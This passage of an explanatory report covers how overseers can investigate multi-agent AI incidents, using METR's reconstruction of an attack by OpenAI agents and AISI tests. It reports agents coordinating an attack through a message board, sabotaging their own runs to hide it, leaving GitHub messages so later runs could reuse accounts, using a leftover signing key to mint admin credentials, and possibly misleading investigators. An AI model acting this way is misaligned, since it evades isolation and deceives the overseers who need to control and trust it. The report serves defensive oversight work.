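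An overseer could see how the attack was organised only by comparing transcripts. While it was active, one agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the message board, and the recipients often passed work on. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work traceable to this agent. Some agents also ruined their own runs to try something for the others, and these runs would look like ordinary failures to anyone who read only the results.

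Runs at different times also turned out not to be isolated from each other. In AISI's tests, an agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub, offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse the accounts and material it had created. Later agents working on the same challenge found and used what it had left. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a similar case at OpenAI, in which a model in a separate test run found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind. The model used the key to create a new administrator credential. The transcript of its run might show the key but not how it got there.

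These agents worked in unusual conditions. OpenAI notes that those in the Hugging Face attack lacked the cybersecurity safeguards and automatic review that its public products have. But the incidents show that separate sandboxes don't isolate agents that can all write to the same server or website, and that giving each run a fresh sandbox doesn't remove what earlier runs left elsewhere. A company could test whether its runs are isolated by having one write a unique, harmless word wherever it can and searching the others for that word.

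### What it took to reconstruct the incident

Two researchers from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

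Most of the transcripts were very long, many of them millions of tokens. If the average was 3 million, one person would need almost a century of full-time work to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which managed large trees of subagents.

This put the investigators in the same position as the user who sees only a summary. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one account did not make clear that an action had been malicious and deceptive. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had themselves run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that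 the model misled the investigators. METR also says an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

The choice of transcripts mattered too. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, it searched for contact with the message board and supplied 1,196, and METR substantially expanded and revised its report. An overseer who searches only for known signs of harm can miss instances that contributed in other ways. Searching for contact with a shared location, such as the message board, finds every instance that was there.

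METR estimates that even the final data covers only a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them, and some of the records were unreliable. The investigation covered only dates that OpenAI chose, and excluded the company's safeguards and any attacks on other targets. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, though METR says the text notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

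OpenAI's review is much larger. Reuters reported in September that the company expected to spend months going through its agents' logs (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*). Roughly 100 people had helped in some way to understand the Hugging Face attack alone. By mid-September, OpenAI had found about two dozen incidents of undesirable behaviour, and the number was still rising, according to one person briefed on the review. Outside researchers had discovered many of the known incidents before OpenAI did. By October 2, the company had alerted more than 100 groups (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*).

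The review of OpenAI's agents covers 50 petabytes of records and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting. Even so, OpenAI did not discover until September 29 that its agents had accessed a New South Wales government website in June, a delay the Guardian attributed to the volume of data.

So joint review is possible, but it can be slow and expensive when a company has to go back over everything its agents have done. Most companies have far fewer records to review than OpenAI. They could also spread out the work by grouping events by shared file or server as they happen, which would give a later investigation somewhere to start.

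### How dividing the work can help an overseer

Subagents can also make oversight easier, because an overseer knows what to expect from an agent with a narrow task. If the third subagent's brief lists 30 files, a short program can compare the list with the files the subagent changed and flag any others. A lone agent responsible for the whole migration might need to open the customer database, but a subagent told to convert 30 files has less reason to. This works only if the brief is specific, since almost any action could fit an instruction to "fix whatever is needed".

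Limiting permissions reduces how much an overseer has to read. If only the second subagent can open the customer database, only its transcript can show records leaving the database. As with planted text, though, the restriction has to cover the whole path, here from the database to the published folder, so the scaffold would also have to stop the second subagent from writing customer data to the shared folder. A developer can easily overlook such a connection. In the Hugging Face incident, permission to install software was enough to let agents communicate. After its own incident, AISI began adding finer controls on internet access, and its report says that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its limits.

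Working in a team also forces agents to put some of their plans into words. If the migration's four briefs and four reports average 500 tokens each, an overseer can read them all in about twelve minutes. METR relied heavily on such messages and traced them to the agents that wrote and read them. To check for missing transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had created each one.

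But the agents' messages were hard for people to understand. The first on the main board ended "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", which meant roughly that no other part of the program used the faulty code's output and that the agent wanted suggestions. Other agents often understood such messages at once, and METR suggests this may be because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. A developer can ask an orchestrator to write in full sentences, though a clear brief or report can still omit something important or be false.

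METR's experience is only indirect evidence about subagents, because nobody designed the message board for oversight and the agents using it were trying to cheat. A better test would plant the same accident in jobs done by a lone agent and by a team, then give reviewers equal time to find it. For the leaked records, reviewers of the lone agent would have the clear advantage of a single transcript containing both the copying and the publishing, although the two might be hundreds of thousands of tokens apart.
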